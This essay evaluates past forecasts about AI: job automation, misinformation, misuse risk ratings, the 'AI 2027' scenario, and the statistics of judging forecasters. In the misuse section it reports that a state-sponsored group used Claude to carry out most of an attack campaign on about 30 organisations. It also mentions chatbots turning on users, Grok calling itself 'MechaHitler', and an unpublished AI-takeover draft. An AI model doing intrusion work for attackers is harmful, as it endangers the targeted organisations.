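People usually quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete as a five-year forecast, but a longer version in Inside Story includes "It might be ten years". The ten years end in 2026, and radiologists are still in demand. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

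Hinton has since narrowed his claim. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to interpret most scans together, which would make radiologists much more efficient. That is a different forecast, and it would support his advice to stop training radiologists only if the gain in efficiency outpaced the growth in demand for scans.

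The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. Besides reading images, radiologists choose which ones to take, use live images to guide procedures, explain results and overrule the software when they know something it doesn't. David Autor, a labour economist quoted in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025), thinks people who predict that jobs will vanish underestimate this complexity.

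Suppose, as an invented example, that reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI halves the time per scan. Each patient then needs 25% less of a radiologist's time. If hospitals order a third more scans because the population is ageing and scans have become cheaper, they need as many radiologists as before. Hinton's remark left out the rest of the job and the growth in demand.

### The 47% of American jobs

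In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning that the occupations were potentially automatable over some unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took the figure to mean that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

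Frey and Osborne first judged, with a group of machine-learning researchers, whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine features of each job, such as how much originality or manual dexterity it requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations to which the model gave more than a 70% probability of being automatable. It is based on the researchers' opinions about what technology could do, and not on data about wages, laws or the cost of the machines.

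American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and well over 150 million in 2025, while unemployment fell from more than 7% to about 4%. The number of accountants and auditors also grew, although the model rated their work 94% likely to be automatable. These figures count heavily against the popular version of the claim. They hardly test the original claim, because a job can be automatable while people continue to do it, and the second decade of the forecast doesn't end until 2033.

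The estimate also assumes that a computer can do either all of an occupation or none of it. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of the tasks that individual workers perform. They found that only about 9% of jobs were highly automatable, because most people in the supposedly vulnerable occupations also do things that are hard to automate. Their figure, too, measures technical potential. A forecast of unemployment based on either number would also have to estimate how quickly employers will adopt the technology and what the displaced workers will do next.

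### Entry-level office jobs

In his best-known warning about work, Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Nothing on this scale has happened yet, but the period has more than three years left, and Amodei said only that it "could" happen.

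Unemployment is easy to check, but "entry-level white-collar jobs" is not an official category, so a grader would first have to choose which occupations and ages to count.

Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed well below 10%, if many of the people displaced found other work. It is therefore best to grade the two parts of the warning separately. To raise unemployment from 4% to 10%, AI would have to put another 6% of the labour force out of work. If all of these people came from the lost half of entry-level office jobs, those jobs would have to make up about 12% of the labour force today, and none of the people displaced could find other work. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only 6% unemployment in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly.

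AI's ability to do a junior employee's tasks doesn't by itself show that employers will want fewer junior employees. A firm may use the time saved to take on more work, or keep hiring graduates because it will need experienced people later.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such companies would show that a business can become very valuable with almost no junior staff, though a few of them would hardly affect national employment.

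### Two readings of the young-worker gap

The strongest evidence that AI has begun to affect young people's jobs comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that since late 2022, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A year later they put the gap at 19%.

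The researchers think AI is probably part of the cause. Employment held up among older workers in the same occupations, and young workers fared worst in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. The gap also remained when the researchers compared jobs within the same firm, so it can't simply reflect a bad year at companies that employ many programmers. One possible explanation is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

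Other economists think these young people may have entered the labour market at a bad time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The decline also began around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the American economy was not changing unusually fast. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours.

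These findings don't necessarily conflict. A fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in a few occupations would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Danish data come from a different labour market and end before the American gap reached its present size. The gap has kept growing since Congress reversed the tax change in July 2025, which weakens the tax explanation, although hiring may take time to recover.

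AI seems likely to have contributed, but its share of the 19% is unknown. The figure measures the fall in young workers' employment relative to the comparison group, not the share of them who lost their jobs. For example, it would be 19% if their employment fell by 12.5% while the comparison group's grew by 8%. A better test would be whether firms that use AI heavily cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't. If the fall is just as large at firms that hardly use AI, something else is causing most of it.

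### Election propaganda

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned in the accompanying report that AI would make false content easier to produce just as nearly three billion people were due to vote.

Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice told people not to vote. But AI-generated misinformation was less widespread that year than many had feared. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from around the world and found that half involved no intention to deceive.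 They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI.

Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers may miss the most convincing fakes. The experts' ranking also gave no numbers, so we can't say how far off it was. Still, the forecasters who expected a flood of fakes seem to have assumed that propagandists were short of content. Photo editing and misleading captions had already made false content easy to produce. Propagandists lacked a large audience that would believe it and might change its vote, and better image generators did little to provide one.

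### Cyberattacks and other misuse

The AI Digest survey measured misuse only indirectly, through OpenAI's risk ratings.

| Would OpenAI raise its rating by the end of 2025? | Median probability | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

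The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but it depends on how one disputed question was resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved, because OpenAI had changed how it assessed those risks. The organisers later counted it as a yes. Without that question, the average would be 0.14, which is quite good.

Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people with little training to create such a weapon. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and they seem to have been right, but the rating could also rise if AI gave novices meaningful help with known ones. A higher rating is a company's judgement of what its model could do, and doesn't mean that anyone has used it to cause harm.

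Harm from hacking has followed AI's abilities much more quickly. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered fully automated advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. Anthropic reported that by September a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so the attack wasn't fully automated, but it came much closer than many would have expected in May.

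That account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders couldn't check the percentage. Anthropic also reported that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes gave the attackers login details that didn't work. Such errors would rule out a medical product, but an attacker can try the login details and discard the bad ones. A small group can also adopt a new tool without waiting for a regulator's approval or for a large organisation to change how it works. An adoption delay estimated from hospitals or insurance companies would therefore be too long for cyberattacks.

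## Grading a scenario

A scenario contains dozens of claims, many of which depend on earlier ones, so a grader can't score it like a single probability. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Requiring every step to happen is the wrong test, because even a writer with excellent judgement would fail it about nine times in ten.

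In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews Daniel Kokotajlo, who admits that a full story will get many things wrong. He writes scenarios anyway, because spelling out each step can show him that an idea he had dismissed is plausible, or that one he had believed is incoherent.

The dates in such a story also tend to be too early. Suppose a story has five steps in a row, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer picks the likelier duration every time, the story will last 15 months. The average duration is 27 months, and the chance of finishing in 15 is only 8%. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review of the scenario's first six months, suspected that the scenario had this fault. One of the scenario's writers answered that they had partly picked the likeliest next event and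 partly aimed for a story that was plausible overall. Events will usually happen somewhat later than in a scenario written like this, so its dates need correcting before anyone uses them as forecasts.

### The procedure

1. List every checkable claim, with its date, before looking up any results.
2. Mark the claims that were already true or widely expected when the scenario came out.
3. Grade events separately from quantities.
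4. Calculate a pace multiplier for each quantity.
5. Report how many claims nobody can grade yet, or ever.

The list of predictions comes first because a grader who starts from the news will mostly remember the claims that came true. An AI model can help compile it. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader gave Kokotajlo's earlier scenario to OpenAI's o3-mini, which found two predictions the reader had overlooked. The model was much worse at grading predictions, though it had no web search.

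For the second step, the same review uses a five-point scale from the research group Arb. A claim scores 1 if it was already common knowledge, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but in line with the trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on.

The pace multiplier compares the time the scenario allowed for a change with the time it took:

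pace multiplier = months allowed / months taken

A multiplier of 0.5 means that reality is moving half as fast as the story. If a milestone hasn't arrived yet, the grader can look up when the story reaches today's value. If that happens 10 months into the story and 16 months have really passed, the multiplier is 10/16, or about 0.63.

### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) came out more than a year before ChatGPT and describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* graded 35 claims about the first three years.

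| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. A decline is expected, because each year's guesses build on those for the year before. One person made these judgements in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

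Kokotajlo got several predictions right. He expected the revenue from language models in 2023 to repay their training costs within about a year. For 2025 he wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them run longer before answering, which is a fair description of reasoning models. He also foresaw "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check each other's work, now called agent frameworks. For 2026 he predicted useful AI assistants, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and no visible acceleration in world economic growth.

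Graders can disagree even about a simple sentence. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* counts the timing of American limits on chip exports to China as an error, because they came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024. But Kokotajlo's chapter on 2024 says only that the two countries "are in a full-on chip battle now", which was true, so his original wording deserves a better grade than Alexander's summary of it.

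The largest miss is about propaganda. In the story, AI shapes opinion so effectively that by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship, and Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email program and payment system. Kokotajlo told Collier that he basically got this wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. A prediction shouldn't count as correct if nobody can detect the effect. He also predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most of them were late and the shortage got worse.

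His prediction about the board game Diplomacy was right about the result but wrong about the cause. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025, and training on such games to produce the first good assistants. A program called Cicero played at that level in 2022, though only when its opponents didn't know they were facing a machine. Developers then trained assistants on programming, mathematics and web research instead. It helps to list causes as separate claims, because a scenario is supposed to show how events are connected.

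People disagree about how surprising the hits were. Thane (2025), a reader who compared the two scenarios, found the 2021 one startlingly prescient and *AI 2027* rather ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the 2021 story "about right" when it appeared. So he had written down what a small group of well-informed people already believed. Most experts seem not to have been in that group, since AI researchers forecast poorly in Grace's survey a year later.

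The published story also stops just before its boldest part. Kokotajlo later commented under it that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. Anyone who grades only the published years leaves out the claims most likely to be wrong.

### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents get steadily better at programming during 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they automate the company's research and soon reach superintelligence. In February 2026 the scenario's own writers at the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the other claims on schedule. In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

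| Claim | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | At the end of 2025, about where the story began |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
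| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| Chinese models' lag behind OpenBrain | About 6 months | About 4 months |

SWE-bench is the scenario's clearest miss of the first year. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% at the start of the story to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were also too optimistic about this benchmark, so the mistake was a common one.

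*Checking in on AI-2027* graded the same benchmark much more leniently. It credited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September 2025 and concluded that progress was weeks rather than months behind the scenario. That score came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them, and one commenter thought it shouldn't count. The commenter calculated that even if it did, scores had risen by two points a month, a third slower than the three points the scenario required. Another commenter pointed out that a one-month delay is 20% to 25% of a four-month forecast.

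The revenue prediction was slightly too low, but it deserves credit because the fairly optimistic respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

The valuation shows how a multiplier works. OpenBrain was due to reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or roughly 0.33. It is this low partly because the milestone was due so soon. The same four-month delay on a milestone due after two years would give 24/28, or 0.86. A private company's valuation also jumps when it sells shares, so a single late sale can sharply lower an early multiplier. By the spring of 2026 the group considered valuations about on trend.

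Uplift here means how much AI speeds up a company's software research as a whole, not just its coding. The scenario's account of 2027 depends more on uplift than on anything else in the table, and uplift is the hardest to measure. In METR's first trial, early-2025 tools made experienced developers slower. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median coding speed-up of 2x, from which the group infers a research speed-up of much less than 2x. The grade therefore compares the scenario's guess with a guess about the actual uplift.

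In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project in mid-2026 and gives it priority for chips. The group admitted in August that this prediction looked wrong. The scenario's technology forecast was more accurate, since Chinese models were only slightly closer to American ones than predicted. The guess that China would have 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable to the group, though they had little data to check it against.

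### How the total changes

The February total depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on how it did so. Without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

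Suppose seven predictions in the computing power category have a multiplier of 1, and eight others, two in each of four categories, have a multiplier of 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73, but the average over categories is 0.60. The group prefers to average over categories because it is more unsure what a given amount of computing power will produce than how much of it there will be. That is a good reason if the aim is to forecast AI's abilities, but someone forecasting electricity use would sensibly give computing power more weight.

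The August total isn't directly comparable because the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company, for lack of data, and replaced its single estimate of uplift with one for public models and one for internal models.

Dropping predictions can change the overall figure even if nothing happens in the world. Multipliers of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.64, but without the lowest they average 0.75. In this case some of the dropped predictions had gone well, so the deletions didn't all move the average in the same direction. A scenario's record should keep old benchmark targets because they are among the few claims whose deadlines have passed, even though they are little help in measuring today's pace once models have met them. To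 learn whether progress sped up between February and August, a grader would have to score the same list of predictions on both dates.

A reader can also use a total to adjust the scenario's dates. The events of 2027 take place between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The AI Futures Project moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects companies to add chips and staff more slowly. Both versions assume that the later chapters will be late for the same reasons as the earlier ones. But the chapters on 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development, and results from 2025 hardly test that.

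### Objections to the authors' grade

The most obvious objection is that the writers graded themselves. In their defence, they published every numerical prediction in a spreadsheet, so readers can redo the arithmetic and disagree. They also led with 65% when they could have led with 84%, and in August they named their prediction about public attention to AI as their biggest error.

The verdict that most of the other claims were on pace is harder to check. The scenario predicted that AI agents would take instructions through the office programs Slack and Teams. The group found that such use was not especially large but judged the prediction correct in spirit. The scenario also expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots turned on their users unprompted. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", which the group lists as a potential counterexample.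 But it notes that a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and that Grok's was partly provoked. An outside grader would probably have marked both claims "partly right".

Baselines cause a subtler problem, because the group has since changed its mind about how much AI helped researchers in early 2025. Suppose the writers thought this uplift was 1.3 at the start and would reach 1.5 by a certain date. They now believe it started at 1.1 and has reached 1.34. Uplift has made 20% of the expected progress if measured from the old baseline, but 120% if measured from the new one. Kokotajlo argues that the group's low score for uplift reflects a lower starting point rather than slower growth. Slower growth would lengthen the whole timeline, whereas a lower start delays it by a roughly fixed amount. Either way, AI is giving researchers less help than predicted by now, so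 the prediction as published was wrong.

METR's time horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the group's first published graph, which the group says contained an error. A grader should use the curve that readers saw, and can report the corrected one beside it.

Some sentences are too vague for any baseline and should be counted as ungradable. The scenario said that models would be "frequently updated", and the group gave itself credit because companies now release new versions more often. One reader had taken the sentence to mean daily or weekly retraining on the news, and would have given it a B or B minus. AI Futures Project staff replied that the reader had misread it, because the scenario introduces continual learning only in early 2027. The reply is fair, but the sentence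 gave no frequency, so almost any release schedule would have satisfied it.

### An outside tracker

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's writers made the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026). AI agents collect evidence on each of 53 predictions, and the consultant approves every status change. These were the results in April 2026.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
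| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker counts the first three rows as successes, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. The share rises to 61% without the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well, so the choice of denominator matters more than any single verdict. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of its reference points, so its rough agreement with those grades is weaker support than it seems.

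The tracker's most interesting finding is that dangers arrived before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic found thousands of security flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. The tracker matches this to Agent-2, a model that appears in the story in early 2027, and calls it about a year early. But FutureSearch (2026) quotes a passage set in late 2025, in which training an earlier model to program makes it "a good hacker". Measured against that passage, Mythos was a few months late. Matching a real event to a fictional one is a judgement, and a careful grader would make it before knowing the date.

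### A list of limits, and "Situational Awareness"

A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wished somebody had written an equally detailed story with slower progress, because without one to compare, nobody could say whether the scenario's errors were large. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that 2027 would look much like 2025 is too short to use for that comparison. *Hurtling through 2026* comes closer, with ten predictions about what AI would not do in 2026.

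One of them gave an 80% chance that AI would not play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. The conditions were strict, with no special training for the game and little help from the surrounding software. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, but it needed about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which the forecaster thought wasn't far from a child's time. The prediction has therefore probably failed, for a Brier score of 0.64. (The forecaster delegated much of the grading to two AI models, one of which was Fable.)

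One such miss proves little. A count taken in August is too harsh on the forecaster, because the other predictions can fail early but can't succeed before 31 December. We can't calculate a pace multiplier from a list of limits, because it contains no path to compare with events.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) describes a path to advanced AI, predicting AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. "On track" isn't a final grade, so the only prediction settled so far is the wrong one. The scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change each grade, which few others do, although its author estimates that AI wrote more than 30%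 of the text.

*How did Leopold do* (2026), for which Claude did most of the analysis in March, instead picks revenue as the clearest miss. The essay predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time was $60 billion. But the deadline was still months away, and $60 billion is only about three quarters of a doubling short of the target. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion. The prediction came true roughly on time if it covers the industry, but it failed if it means a single company.

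The essay's main claim is unresolved and will be hard to grade. The *Two-Year Scorecard* quotes Aschenbrenner as calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". That phrase isn't a probability, so even if AGI clearly hasn't arrived by then, it won't be possible to tell from it how wrong he was.

The one prediction of the eight that the scorecard marks as wrong is that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade away. But according to the scorecard, the essay's argument about China partly depends on that prediction. If strong models are free to download, keeping American companies' models secret does less to preserve a lead. A grader who only counts verdicts will miss this, so it helps to list beside each failed claim the later claims that depend on it.

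## How much a good record proves

A good forecasting record can come from skill, luck, or a consistent bias that happened to match events. Even real skill may not carry over to another subject or a longer period. So after grading someone's past forecasts, a reader still has to decide how far to rely on the next one.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose forecaster A's average Brier score is 0.03 better than forecaster B's on the same questions. That is a useful lead, almost a quarter of what good forecasters gain over a 50% guess on Metaculus. On any single question, though, either of them can win by much more than 0.03. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question, the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.2/√n. Statisticians usually want a lead of at least 1.96 standard errors before they treat it as more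 than chance, so the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.03)² ≈ 171

Even that many questions may not be enough. If A's true lead is exactly 0.03, the measured lead will fall below 0.03 about half the time, and A will then fail the test. A needs about 350 questions to pass four times in five.

It takes roughly 100 questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, needed nine months to build a record of that length. Hardly anyone who forecasts AI has such a record. Only four questions about AI's abilities had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute graded its 2022 tournament, and AI Forecast Ledger's five settled forecasts come from several people.

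Even a comparison on 99 questions can fail to show which of two teams forecasts better. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten of its best human forecasters with a team of ten AI systems on 99 questions. Each question's score was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The humans won by an average of 1.25 points. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the right answer about 1% more probability, in relative terms, than the AI team did. But the 95% interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to an AI lead of 2.37. With that much variation between questions, confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 800 questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans had led by 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29. We can therefore be much surer that the AI team has improved than that either team is now ahead.

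A lead that fails the test is still weak evidence of skill, and a lead that passes is probably exaggerated, because luck helps people to the top of a ranking. A simple formula corrects for this:

best estimate of true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error and s is how much forecasters of this kind really differ in skill. The table assumes s is 0.02, the average true lead is zero, and A's measured score is 0.03 better than B's.

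| Independent questions | Standard error | Best estimate of A's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 171 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.024 |

### Questions that succeed or fail together

Forecasts about AI benchmarks are not independent, because one better language model raises many scores at once. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of ρ between any two questions, then n questions carry as much information as

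n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 40 benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 40/12.7, or about three. Someone who led by 0.03 on those 40 questions therefore belongs in the first row of the table, where almost the whole lead disappears. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, since even a million of them would be worth only 3.3 independent questions. Variety helps more. If the 40 questions covered four unrelated subjects, such as benchmarks, revenue, hiring and legislation, with the same correlation inside each subject, they would be worth about 11.

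Forecasters with a bad record can use the same argument in their own defence. According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts think the repeated underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 may be one correlated failure, and expect forecasts to return to normal accuracy later. It is fair to count the underestimates as one mistake, but forecasters kept making it for four years, even though they could have corrected it as new results came out. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though this is still unconfirmed.

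### Choosing the winners afterwards

If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get all ten right. Anyone who hears only about that person will think the result came from skill.

ForecastBench, the test that gives forecasters a market price with some of its questions, shows how to allow for this. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 437 did clearly worse than the market price, and the other 90 might be about as good as it. Chance alone should make about two of those 90 look better than the market, and two did, a system from the company Cassi AI and the median forecast of the superforecasters.

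Dominus still takes both results seriously, because other people had publicly named these two forecasters weeks before the analysis. The argument works well for the superforecasters, because they had earned their reputation in earlier tournaments. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was at the top of the same leaderboard. New AI systems enter every two weeks, and one superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

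Stories about profits are harder to correct, because nobody keeps a list of the people who lost money. The founder of one forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler could do the same by winning 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts if the bets are fair. If the story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence for the story is the founder's word.

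Selection can favour a whole community as well as one person. Imagine that one group always forecasts faster AI progress than the trend and another always forecasts slower progress, and that neither looks at any evidence. After five fast years, everyone in the first group has an excellent record and can quote dozens of others who agree. The same would be true of the second group after five slow years. The number of correct forecasts hardly matters, because they all depend on how fast progress was in that period.

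Checking whether forecasters also knew where progress would be slow helps to tell skill from a habit of expecting rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's staff passed a small test of this kind in the AI Digest survey, when they correctly expected a smaller rise in public concern about AI than the median respondent did. The specialists in the 2022 tournament did less well, since they expected rapid progress in both AI and clean energy but were right only about AI.

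### Forecasts that take decades to score

Few long-range forecasts have a usable score. Many old ones are too imprecise to score, and as Open Philanthropy points out, the data needed to check a forecast may no longer be reliable by the time it comes due. The best test so far uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and other well-informed people in 1988 and 1997. He asked how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether certain borders would change.

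The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising more alarms. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. Scores got worse over longer periods in both subjects, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

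The nuclear result is weaker than it looks. Its test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate observations, but many countries appear six times, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status. Just four specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They also chose variables that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. The study makes it hard to argue that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but it gives much less reason to trust 25-year forecasts of AI, whose abilities change far faster than the number of nuclear powers.

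The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. The specialists gave a 5% chance of a war within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average log penalty would have been 3.21, compared with 2.63 for the others. A forecaster who calls a catastrophe unlikely can score well for decades and then lose the whole advantage if it happens. The two groups' forecasts for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%) were almost identical, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

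Skill in one subject also doesn't always carry over to another. Superforecasters, who are skilled at geopolitics, still made large errors about AI, and the AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks far better than revenue. It is safest to rely on a record only for questions similar in subject and time span to the ones it covers.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Some AI forecasting systems have answered thousands of questions on ForecastBench, far more than any person who forecasts AI. People still disagree about how good these systems are, mainly because the human record needed for comparison is small.

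*AIA Forecaster* made an early claim of parity with superforecasters in November 2025, reporting statistically indistinguishable results on ForecastBench. That comparison used questions whose answers were already known, and a system that searches the web for old news may find them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, made the same claim for systems that had forecast events before they happened. The best of them, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

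The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, since a very small sample would give the same result even for forecasters who differed greatly. On market questions, Dominus finds that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but each figure could easily be off by 0.017.

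The human figure comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it warns that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

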